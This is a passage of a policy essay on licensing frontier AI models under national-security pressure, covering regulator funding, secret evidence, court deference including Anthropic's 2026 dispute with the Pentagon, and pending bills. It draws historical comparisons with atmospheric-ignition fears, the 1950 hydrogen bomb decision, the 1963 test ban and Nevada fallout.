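Underfunding can also weaken an agency without any change to its legal powers. Rasser put CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. Rasser wants that money to come from Congress instead of industry fees. This would also avoid the kind of pressure that Trump's order puts on the NRC by capping the fees it can charge for slow reviews.

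A shortage of staff is especially dangerous if the law treats a missed deadline as approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if it misses its deadline. Suppose the agency has one team, which reviews one model at a time and takes 30 days for each. It can finish twelve reviews a year, so if developers submit eighteen models, six can be released without a completed review.

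Rasser's plan has a similar weakness. To prevent arbitrary shutdowns, it puts the burden of proof on the government and lets restrictions lapse when officials miss their deadlines. This protects a developer from a hostile president, but a president who wants a dangerous model released could let the deadline pass. Keeping a model off the market until its review ends would guard against that, but it would also let officials block a company by doing nothing. A law could apply this stricter default only to models that show specified dangerous capabilities in early tests.

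The more useful part of Rasser's proposal is its range of responses. A narrow flaw would lead to a patch and monitoring, a moderate danger of misuse would lead to restricted access, and an acute threat would lead to an emergency order within 72 hours. An official who can only approve or refuse must weigh a model's whole value to the country against its risk. Restricted access keeps most of that value, particularly for the armed forces, which makes caution easier to defend.

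### Evidence that the regulator cannot check

An intelligence agency could change a licensing decision through its reports, without giving any orders. If approval is certain to stop a rival's release that carries a 4% risk, a report that raises the estimated chance of that release without approval from 10% to 90% raises the neutral threshold from 0.49% to 3.61%. A regulator without access to the underlying intelligence must either trust the report or ignore it.

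American courts faced this difficulty in *United States v. Reynolds*. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. A victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and a safety modification that the Air Force had not made, and contained very little about the equipment. In 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case, partly because details of the aircraft itself might have been sensitive in the early Cold War.

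Secrecy can also help a regulator approve something. When San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace challenged plans to store spent fuel at a California nuclear plant, the NRC refused to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. One of its reasons was that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security information. In 2006 an appeals court rejected that reasoning and required the commission to consider the question. The commission then found no significant effect, but it withheld some of its analysis. The group asked for a closed hearing to examine the evidence, and the commission refused. The court upheld that refusal in 2011, so no opponent was able to test the commission's conclusion.

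In the best-known use of unexplained security evidence in AI, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to Anthropic, the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reported that the government had relied on verbal evidence. An authority that could stop a model on that basis could also approve one by citing an undisclosed threat from China.

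Rasser wants the agency to issue unclassified findings alongside classified ones, run its own secure computers and borrow experts from the National Security Agency. Its own computers would let it repeat a test of an American model but would help less in judging a claim about a secret Chinese one. Borrowed intelligence staff might also be reluctant to contradict their home agency. Permanent staff cleared to see the raw intelligence would be a better check, because they could ask how many independent sources support a claim. They could also record each forecast an intelligence agency supplies, such as a 90% chance of a Chinese release within three months, and compare it with what happened. After a few dozen forecasts, the authority would know how far to trust that agency.

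### When courts defer

*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* is the usual American example of judges deferring to the military. The Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California using sonar that can harm whales and dolphins. Its assessment predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals and 564 injuries, though the Navy pointed out that no one had documented a sonar injury in 40 years of training there. President George W. Bush exempted the exercises from a coastal protection law, but a lower court still imposed six restrictions under a different law.

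The Navy challenged two of the six restrictions on its sonar training. One would have made it switch off the sonar when an animal came within 2,200 yards, and the other would have made it reduce power in certain sea conditions. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted both, while the four that the Navy had not challenged stayed in place. The Court gave "great deference" to officers' judgment of how important the training was, and found that the Navy's interest in it plainly outweighed the harm to the animals. Chief Justice Roberts added that military interests do not always win.

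If judges treated an AI licence the same way, they would defer on A, the number that officials can most easily inflate. They might examine p more closely, since outside scientists can study a model's dangers. The comparison has limits, because an AI catastrophe would kill people, and a judge might be less willing to accept the armed forces' view if doing so could lead to deaths.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much depends on the law and the court involved. The company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered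 every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, all in late February and early March 2026.

The government relied on two laws that are challenged in different courts (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's measures in March. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, and the Pentagon had not considered less intrusive measures, which Congress required it to do. Lin reviewed the government's evidence and called the record "slim". On August 27 the court set the designation aside, finding that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

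The appeals court in Washington gave the government more latitude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a military conflict. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under that law or the Constitution, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

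Critics attacked both rulings. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the armed forces face when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, but agreed that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain.

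Neither court was reviewing a decision to release a dangerous model, so the case is only indirect evidence about licensing. It does suggest that a judge who will not question the Pentagon's view of a threat can still ask whether officials gave notice, considered a milder measure and put their evidence in writing. If a licensing law spelled out such steps, judges could check whether officials had followed them without having to assess a model's military value.

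The case also shows how pressure could reach a regulator through the developer. Anthropic's limits on use were the kind of condition a safety authority might want to attach to a licence. If a company loses government contracts because of such limits, developers will be less willing to propose them.

### Who can challenge an approval?

If the authority refuses to license a model, the developer loses money and can go to court. It may also have constitutional arguments. Mark and Scher concluded that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They thought courts would accept a licensing system with proper procedures. In the 1990s the programmer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an arms-export licence to publish encryption software. A district court agreed that computer code could be speech, and the government's national-security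 argument did not automatically prevail.

Approvals are harder to challenge in court. American courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and a small risk of catastrophe shared by everyone may look too speculative. In 2006, however, the appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide. The extra risk of skin cancer was perhaps 1 in 200,000 per person, but the group had nearly half a million members, so the court expected two to four of them to develop the disease.

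By the same arithmetic, a model with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills five-ninths of humanity would kill about 278 members of a group of 500,000 on average. In the pesticide case, some of the group's members would almost certainly have developed cancer, whereas there is a 99.9% chance that the model kills none of them, so the claim against the model may not be stronger even though the average makes it look that way. A judge would also have to accept the 0.1% estimate, which the authority would dispute. People in other countries would find it harder still to bring a case.

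Court review therefore protects developers from wrongful refusals better than it protects the public from wrongful approvals. Congress could narrow the gap by requiring the authority to explain approvals as fully as refusals, and by giving a government official the job of appealing against approvals. Under the Slaughter ruling, the president could probably fire that official too.

### Fixed limits and published reasons

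Congress could also take some decisions away from the regulator. A 1958 law banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. When the EPA tried to allow pesticide residues that posed a negligible risk, an appeals court ruled in 1992 that the law left no room for exceptions. Loosening the rule for pesticides took a public vote in Congress four years later.

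A limit on the probability of catastrophe would be harder to enforce. The NRC uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets it by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, most of which have long records. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so an official who wanted to approve a model with a 1% risk under a legal limit of 0.01% could simply accept a more optimistic estimate.

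A legal limit based on test results would leave officials less room to give in to security pressure. For example, the law could forbid the release of any model that helps non-experts complete specified steps in making a dangerous pathogen, unless its safeguards withstand a set number of hours of attack by independent testers. Officials could still choose easy tests, and a model might behave better under testing than in use. But outsiders could see which test officials used and whether the model passed.

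Requiring an authority to publish its reasons would help even where the law sets no numerical threshold. Sexton noted that the Trump administration lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's model without explaining the decision or describing what had made the model safe. Rasser's 30-day reviews would end in written findings whether or not they favoured release. If an authority had to publish its estimates of p and of the benefits, along with any weight it gave to competition with China, critics could work out its threshold. Secret annexes would weaken this safeguard, though the Government Accountability Office, which Rasser also wants involved, can employ auditors with security clearances.

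### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme. It would also impose a fine of at least $1 million a day on anyone who deployed such a system without taking part. The fine is for avoiding the tests, so a developer that cooperates could still release a model with alarming results. The department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The department has laboratories that can handle classified work, but it is also responsible for America's nuclear weapons, so the testers would belong to a department with a large stake in national security.

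The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers models after their release. *AI models are escaping their cages* describes it as requiring frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model when a catastrophe threatens. That would make an expiring waiver enforceable for a model on the developer's own servers. It would not recall published weights, and it would help only if someone in authority wanted to shut the model down. It may also conflict with Trump's June memorandum, which bars suppliers from being able to switch off a model that the armed forces depend on.

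Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. The bill addresses control of evidence more directly than the other two, because Congress would learn of a danger even if the administration preferred to keep it quiet. The Center for American Progress described the Frontier Act, another recent bill, as an early attempt at some of the same problems, and wanted Congress to require disclosure and court review for any power to restrict models.

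Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. A law to limit the president's influence over AI releases would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

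## How did governments weigh global danger when they decided to build and test nuclear weapons?

By 1950 American officials had twice had to weigh a danger to the whole world against the fear that an enemy would get a weapon first, and no regulator had the power to refuse permission in either case. During the Second World War they had to rule out that an atomic explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. In 1949 and 1950 they had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

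### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, a process called fission. Teller was already thinking about fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei, and hoped the heat of an atomic bomb could start it in a tank of heavy hydrogen. He then asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei can also fuse if they collide hard enough. If each patch of burning air heated the next enough to burn, the reaction would spread around the world.

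In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe described what happened next. Oppenheimer took the "terrible possibility" to his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", and he thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Konopinski later studied the problem in much more detail at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

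Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in LA-602, a report dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen adds energy to the hot air with how fast electrons in the air lose energy by giving off radiation. The surrounding air is transparent to that radiation, so most of the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby. The fire can spread only if the reactions add energy faster than the radiation carries it away.

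Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, two nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and all the energy stayed where the reaction released it. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at the worst temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. To reach that temperature, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius. This would have taken over a thousand tonnes of nuclear explosive at perfect efficiency, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In such a large volume, Compton scattering would also drain energy from the electrons.

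Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary, which calls a chain reaction in air "impossible" even with far larger bombs. The report's last paragraph is more cautious, citing the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments, and calling further work "highly desirable".

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in The American Weekly that Compton would not go ahead if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* repeats the story and says fear of a German bomb convinced Compton and Oppenheimer that they had to continue while they worked out the risk. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which would be nine times stricter, but Buck's text has three in one million.

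Bethe rejected the story in 1976, writing that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He believed that Compton had never seen the calculations. It is also hard to see how the physics could have produced such a figure, because if losses exceed gains by 1.6 to 1, the air does not burn, and the only remaining probability is the chance that the calculation is wrong. Bethe had been a little less absolute just after the war. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946, reprinted 2020) also reassured the public by explaining that similar reactions run extremely slowly even inside stars.

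If Compton did set the limit, it was not obviously reckless. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. The war had killed more than 25,000 people a day on average. An impartial decision-maker who counted only people already alive could have accepted that risk for a bomb that would shorten the war by a few days. One who also counted future generations would have set a far lower limit. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If the quote is accurate, Compton thought there was a limit to the risk worth taking to defeat Germany.

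Several people could have stopped the first test, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves ran the whole project, and both answered to Secretary of War Henry Stimson and President Truman. But the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the danger with civilian leaders. The public and almost all of Congress did not know that the bomb existed. In Germany, the question apparently reached Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted".

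In March 1946, before the next American tests, an outsider wrote to warn Bethe that an underwater explosion might ignite the sea. He was Percy Bridgman, a physicist who won the Nobel Prize that year. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe very weak. His letter reached Groves, and the underwater test went ahead that July.

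The physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory later calculated that the oceans could burn only if they had twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb. The physicists checked the danger despite the race with Germany, and they had a strong reason to check honestly because a mistake would have killed them too.

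Weapon designers made serious mistakes in other calculations. The 2025 reprint of *1950* (Bethe, 1950), an article about the hydrogen bomb, notes that the Bravo test of March 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected six. The designers had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb's fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion. It is hard to justify claiming that any single calculation has only a three-in-a-million chance of being wrong, unless independent arguments such as Bethe's comparison with the stars support it.

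### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Many of the same physicists had studied the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, since 1942. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how often they changed their minds. In September 1945 Compton reported the view of a panel of four leading scientists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, that "we should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with the Super. By 1947 or 1948 Compton wanted America to have it first. Fermi opposed the bomb in 1945, supported work on it in 1947 and opposed it again in October 1949.

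Galison and Bernstein link the 1947 shift to the Cold War and the failure of talks on international control of atomic energy. The weapon was no less destructive than before. The shift may reflect a growing emphasis on national advantage, but a neutral decision-maker would also have considered the failed talks, since they made the Soviet Union less likely to hold back.

By 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five commissioners, was responsible for American nuclear weapons. A General Advisory Committee of nine scientists, led by Oppenheimer, advised it. Work on the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, was slow until September, when an American plane picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. In October one of the commissioners, Lewis Strauss, called for an effort on the scale of the original atomic bomb project.

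The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied for the same thing in Washington. They warned that the Soviet Union might already be ahead, because the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was an expert on light elements and a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had good reason to try for the next kind. But Kapitsa had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 and lost his institute the following year.

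In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), dated October 30, the eight members who had met in Washington unanimously advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, though they gave it a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. They objected that adding cheap fuel could make the explosion as large as anyone wanted, and that such a weapon would mostly kill civilians. They also knew of no peaceful use for it. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort to build the bomb but could not conclude that the country should refuse it.

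Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, signed a majority annex recommending that the bomb never be produced. They thought "the extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage, and they worried about radioactivity spreading around the world. They argued that building the bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the United States could answer a Soviet attack with its large stock of atomic bombs.

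Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex in which they called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They argued that no ethics that respected human dignity could justify using it, even against residents of an enemy country. But they wanted the United States to renounce it only if other countries joined a pledge to do the same. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country developing the bomb would need to test it, and others would probably detect the test.

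The two annexes come close to a neutral decision, especially where Fermi and Rabi gave enemy civilians the same moral standing as Americans. But the committee also argued from the national interest. The same report recommended more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. Lee DuBridge, another member, calculated in December that a thousandfold increase in energy would destroy only a hundred times the area, because the area grows with the two-thirds power of the energy. Each Super would use materials that could make about eight atomic bombs, and about 30 atomic bombs could be as effective against any realistic target. Allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super was only two or three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed.

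Galison and Bernstein also found a gap in the committee's reasoning. If the majority was right that atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack, it is unclear why Fermi and Rabi made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint. Neither side explained this disagreement, and the members who had accepted slow research since 1947 did not explain why they now opposed the hydrogen bomb.

### How Truman decided

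On November 9, 1949, the commissioners split 3–2 against the hydrogen bomb, with chairman David Lilienthal, Henry Smyth and Sumner Pike opposed and Strauss and Gordon Dean in favor. *Making the H-Bomb* (2009), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the same count. Another article in the magazine names Strauss as the only commissioner who did not side with Lilienthal, but it seems to describe a dispute from before the Soviet test. By the end of January 1950, Lilienthal was the only firm opponent left. Smyth had hinted that he might support the bomb, and Pike said he no longer knew what he thought.

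Strauss had sent Smyth written questions about his position. Smyth agreed that the Russians could probably build the bomb and might try. When Strauss asked whether America could then risk not having one, Smyth wrote "I don't know".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were more certain. On November 23 they called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not, and they thought this outweighed the moral objections. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, said there was no moral difference between one Super and the 143 atomic bombs that would destroy the same area. Karl Compton, Arthur's brother and the head of the Pentagon's research board, argued that holding back was foolish without a way to inspect the other side.

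Truman asked three officials to advise him on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal opposed it and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson favoured it, so their recommendation depended on Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson met Oppenheimer but could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. He was also under attack at home for the communist victory in China. The three officials met only twice, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other.

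On January 31, 1950, Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb at least as far as a test, at a cost of $100 million to $200 million, and reviewing foreign and defence policy at the same time. Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. Acheson had wanted Truman to put off any decision to manufacture the bomb, but gave way when Johnson objected. They took the recommendation to Truman that day, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three said yes, and Truman replied that there was no choice.

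American fear of the Soviet Union, rather than any knowledge of its hydrogen bomb programme, therefore largely decided the matter. Truman asked what the Russians could do, much as officials later counted the missiles Soviet factories could build. Domestic politics also favoured building the bomb. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73% in favour and 18% against, though about half of those questioned would have preferred to seek an agreement with Moscow first. Truman had barred officials and government scientists from discussing the bomb in public, so the people who knew most about it could not join the debate.

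Nobody knew whether the bomb would work, either. According to *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a history of the work at Los Alamos, the laboratory had neither proved nor disproved its two designs a year after the Soviet test. Its scientists had also far underestimated how much tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, the Super needed. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable design until 1951. The first full test, in November 1952, released 10.4 megatons.

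To use the displacement argument, a licensing authority would have had to show that an American hydrogen bomb would prevent a Soviet one. Few of the bomb's supporters claimed this. They argued that it would make a Soviet bomb less dangerous by deterring its use. A neutral decider should count that benefit if it is real, so the remaining question is whether atomic bombs would have been enough to deter an attack.

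### Would waiting have cost much?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, thought the advisers had been right. In Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he asked what would have happened if Truman had followed their advice. In November 1952 the United States also tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which it could have built without developing the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet test of August 1953 used some fusion fuel, but it was no more powerful than that fission bomb and probably less so. The Soviet Union did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955.

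In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and still tested its hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States would have learned of the Soviet test in August 1953 and could have started a crash programme then. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test, and at that pace an American bomb would have come in May 1956, six months after the Soviet one. Until then the United States would have relied on its large stock of atomic bombs and on 500-kiloton atomic bombs, each of which could devastate about a seventh as much area as a 10-megaton explosion.

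York thought the Soviet test would more likely have slipped to 1957 or 1958, after the first American one, because Soviet scientists would have lacked the stimulus of the American tests and the information those tests revealed. He also saw a chance, though much less than an even one, that neither country would have built the bomb before Truman and Stalin gave way to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control. He considered that outcome valuable enough to justify a small risk.

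The main objection is that Truman could not have known these dates. The CIA, Navy, Army and Air Force had all expected the first Soviet atomic bomb too late. The Navy had forecast it by 1965, the Army by 1960 and the Air Force by 1952. Having just learned of their mistake, Truman had little reason to trust a forecast that the Soviet hydrogen bomb was almost six years away. If the Soviets had built one in 1952, the United States might have spent years without an equivalent. Harold Urey, a chemist who supported the bomb, feared that if only the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, it would order America to surrender.

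Soviet evidence also weakens York's more hopeful cases. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from building the bomb, and that Stalin's circle would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The displacement argument fails on the same evidence, because an American bomb could not have stopped the Soviet one either.

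York makes a better case for a limited delay than for renouncing the bomb. The United States could have offered the pledge Fermi and Rabi suggested, kept up its research, and built the bomb if the Soviet Union refused or tested one. Even judging by what officials knew in January 1950, it would have lost little by doing so. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever raised the possibility of an alternative with the other, and they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

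### The test ban of 1963

Thirteen years later, in August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in the oceans and in outer space (Wiesner and York, 1964, *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*). An informal pause in testing had ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed its tests and set off the largest bomb in history. The treaty lasted, and none of the three tested in the atmosphere again.

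Much like Fermi and Rabi's pledge, the treaty relied on each country's ability to detect forbidden explosions with its own instruments, so neither had to trust the other or admit inspectors. It allowed underground tests because small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on inspections.

The treaty also did little to limit either side's weapons programs. Both kept their hydrogen bombs and developed new ones through hundreds of underground tests. The American Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued and the country stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first atomic bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

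The treaty is evidence that a state in a race will sometimes give up something for the safety of others, although each government was also protecting its own citizens from fallout and gave up very little national advantage. This suggests that rivals will accept a limit more readily when each can see whether the other complies and when the limit leaves most of their military power intact. Refusing to release an AI model can meet the second condition, because the armed forces can still use the model. The first condition is harder to meet. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but nothing comparable can detect a data centre training a dangerous model.

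### How far the comparison with AI goes

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the bomb as a well-documented example that people building AI might learn from. The closest parallel is in how officials reasoned about the hydrogen bomb in 1950, when a small group decided in secret, under pressure from the armed forces and Congress, and relied on guesses about a rival. The General Advisory Committee, the expert body closest to a neutral decision-maker, could only advise. An AI licensing authority would have a legal power to refuse, but a president who can fire its leaders could still put it in much the same position.

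Unlike an AI licensing authority, the US government was the hydrogen bomb's developer and only customer as well as the judge of whether to build it. Truman could not get the bomb's military benefits without building it, so his 1950 decision is a better guide to licensing the development of an AI model than to licensing its release.

The Super and frontier AI models also differ in their benefits. The advisers could not name a peaceful use for the Super, so an impartial decision-maker could weigh only deterrence against the danger. A frontier model may also help to cure diseases or make people richer, so a government that approves a risky one is not necessarily showing the bias that critics saw in Truman's decision.

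Most of the hydrogen bomb's danger lay in its use. After Truman approved the bomb, a catastrophe still required some leader to order an attack, and so far none has. A released AI model could cause a catastrophe without any further decision by the government that approved it. The atmospheric ignition problem is closer to AI, since the feared catastrophe would have come from the test itself. Physicists could determine whether ignition would occur by comparing two rates of energy flow, but no one has a similar calculation for whether an AI system will stay under human control.

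## What happened when one agency both built nuclear weapons and judged their safety?

The Atomic Energy Commission judged the safety of its own work. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project, and it designed, tested and manufactured warheads for the armed forces. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission to both promote the new industry and license its reactors. The commission also had to protect the public from radiation, including radiation from its own tests and factories.

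Critics came to doubt that one agency could do all of this honestly. On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law that broke up the commission (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian licensing, and a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over the weapons. The American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) describes a letter in which three members of Congress recalled that the law was meant to end the conflict between promoting the nuclear industry and regulating it, partly to make the public more confident in its safety. Lawmakers also wanted a single agency for energy research after the oil embargo of 1973.

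When Congress separated civilian nuclear work from military work, it gave power companies a regulator that built nothing, but it let the energy agency keep making warheads and deciding for itself whether they were safe. The weapons program is therefore a better guide than civilian regulation to an AI authority whose government wants to use the models it reviews.

### Fallout from the Nevada tests

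After the war the commission tested its bombs on Pacific islands, which was slow and expensive. In January 1951 it began testing in Nevada, and by 1962 it had set off about 100 nuclear explosions there in the open air. Scientists who met at Los Alamos in August 1950 to discuss the site had accepted that people downwind might receive slightly more radiation than doctors considered absolutely safe. The commission preferred to test when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so much of the fallout landed on ranches and small towns in Nevada and southern Utah.

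On May 19, 1953, a 32-kiloton test called Harry dropped fallout on St. George, Utah, a town of about 5,000 people. Officials stopped cars to check for contamination and asked residents to stay indoors for a few hours, but did not warn them about drinking fresh milk. That spring about 4,400 sheep died in herds that had grazed near the test site. Some veterinarians who examined them suspected radiation, but the commission announced in January 1954 that radiation had not contributed to the deaths. The ranchers sued and lost. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them concluded that the government had deceived his court, though an appeals court overturned that finding.

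The commission's public advice was consistently reassuring. In a 1957 pamphlet, it told people near the test site that the best thing to do about fallout was not to worry about it. In 1955, when the commissioners discussed complaints from Utah, Thomas Murray insisted that nothing must interfere with the tests. Companies that could threaten to sue got better information. After radioactive snow fell near Kodak's factory in Rochester, New York, in 1951, the commission agreed to give film manufacturers advance notice of tests so they could protect their products.

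Some of the danger was not obvious at first. The commission's monitors mostly measured gamma rays outdoors, but the largest doses to many children came from radioactive iodine-131 in milk. Cows ate the iodine on contaminated grass and passed it into their milk, and it collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it. Officials knew about this route by October 1957, when a reactor fire at Windscale forced Britain to pour away milk from nearby farms. Yet when Harold Knapp, a scientist at the commission, calculated in the early 1960s that children near the Nevada site had received high thyroid doses, some of his colleagues resisted publishing the result.

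In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests had given the 160 million people then living in the United States an average thyroid dose of about 2 rads. Young children typically received several times more. One of the institute's scientists estimated that this would eventually cause about 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, or about one for every 3,300 people, with a plausible range of 11,300 to 212,000 cases. Most patients survive thyroid cancer, and nobody can tell which cases the fallout caused.

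A warning about milk would have caused little disruption. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than 1% is left after eight weeks. Families could have used powdered milk in the meantime, and dairies could have turned the fresh milk into cheese and stored it. The military value of the tests might justify conducting them, but not keeping quiet about the milk, unless officials feared that an informed public would demand an end to testing.

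The tests harmed people downwind, but the commission held the measurements, and only the commission or the president could stop a test. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn residents. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because the law protects officials' policy choices from such suits. Congress apologised and set up a compensation fund in 1990.

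These people were American citizens, so their treatment counts against the idea that a government will be careful whenever its own people are at risk. But officials can ignore a slight rise in cancer over several decades much more easily than a catastrophe that could kill them too.

### Weapons that might go off by accident

A nuclear weapon also endangers the country that owns it. In a typical warhead, a shell of ordinary explosive surrounds a core of plutonium. If the shell detonates evenly, it squeezes the core and starts a nuclear explosion. A fire or a stray bullet would probably set off the shell at a single point, and the uneven blast would scatter plutonium over the area. The core might also produce a small nuclear explosion unless the designers had prevented it.

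In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The bombs' ordinary explosives detonated and spread plutonium over the ice but caused no nuclear explosion. That spring Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the commission, set numerical limits for such accidents. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces them. Under the one-point safety rule, if the explosive goes off at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The warhead's basic design must meet this limit without a separate safety device.

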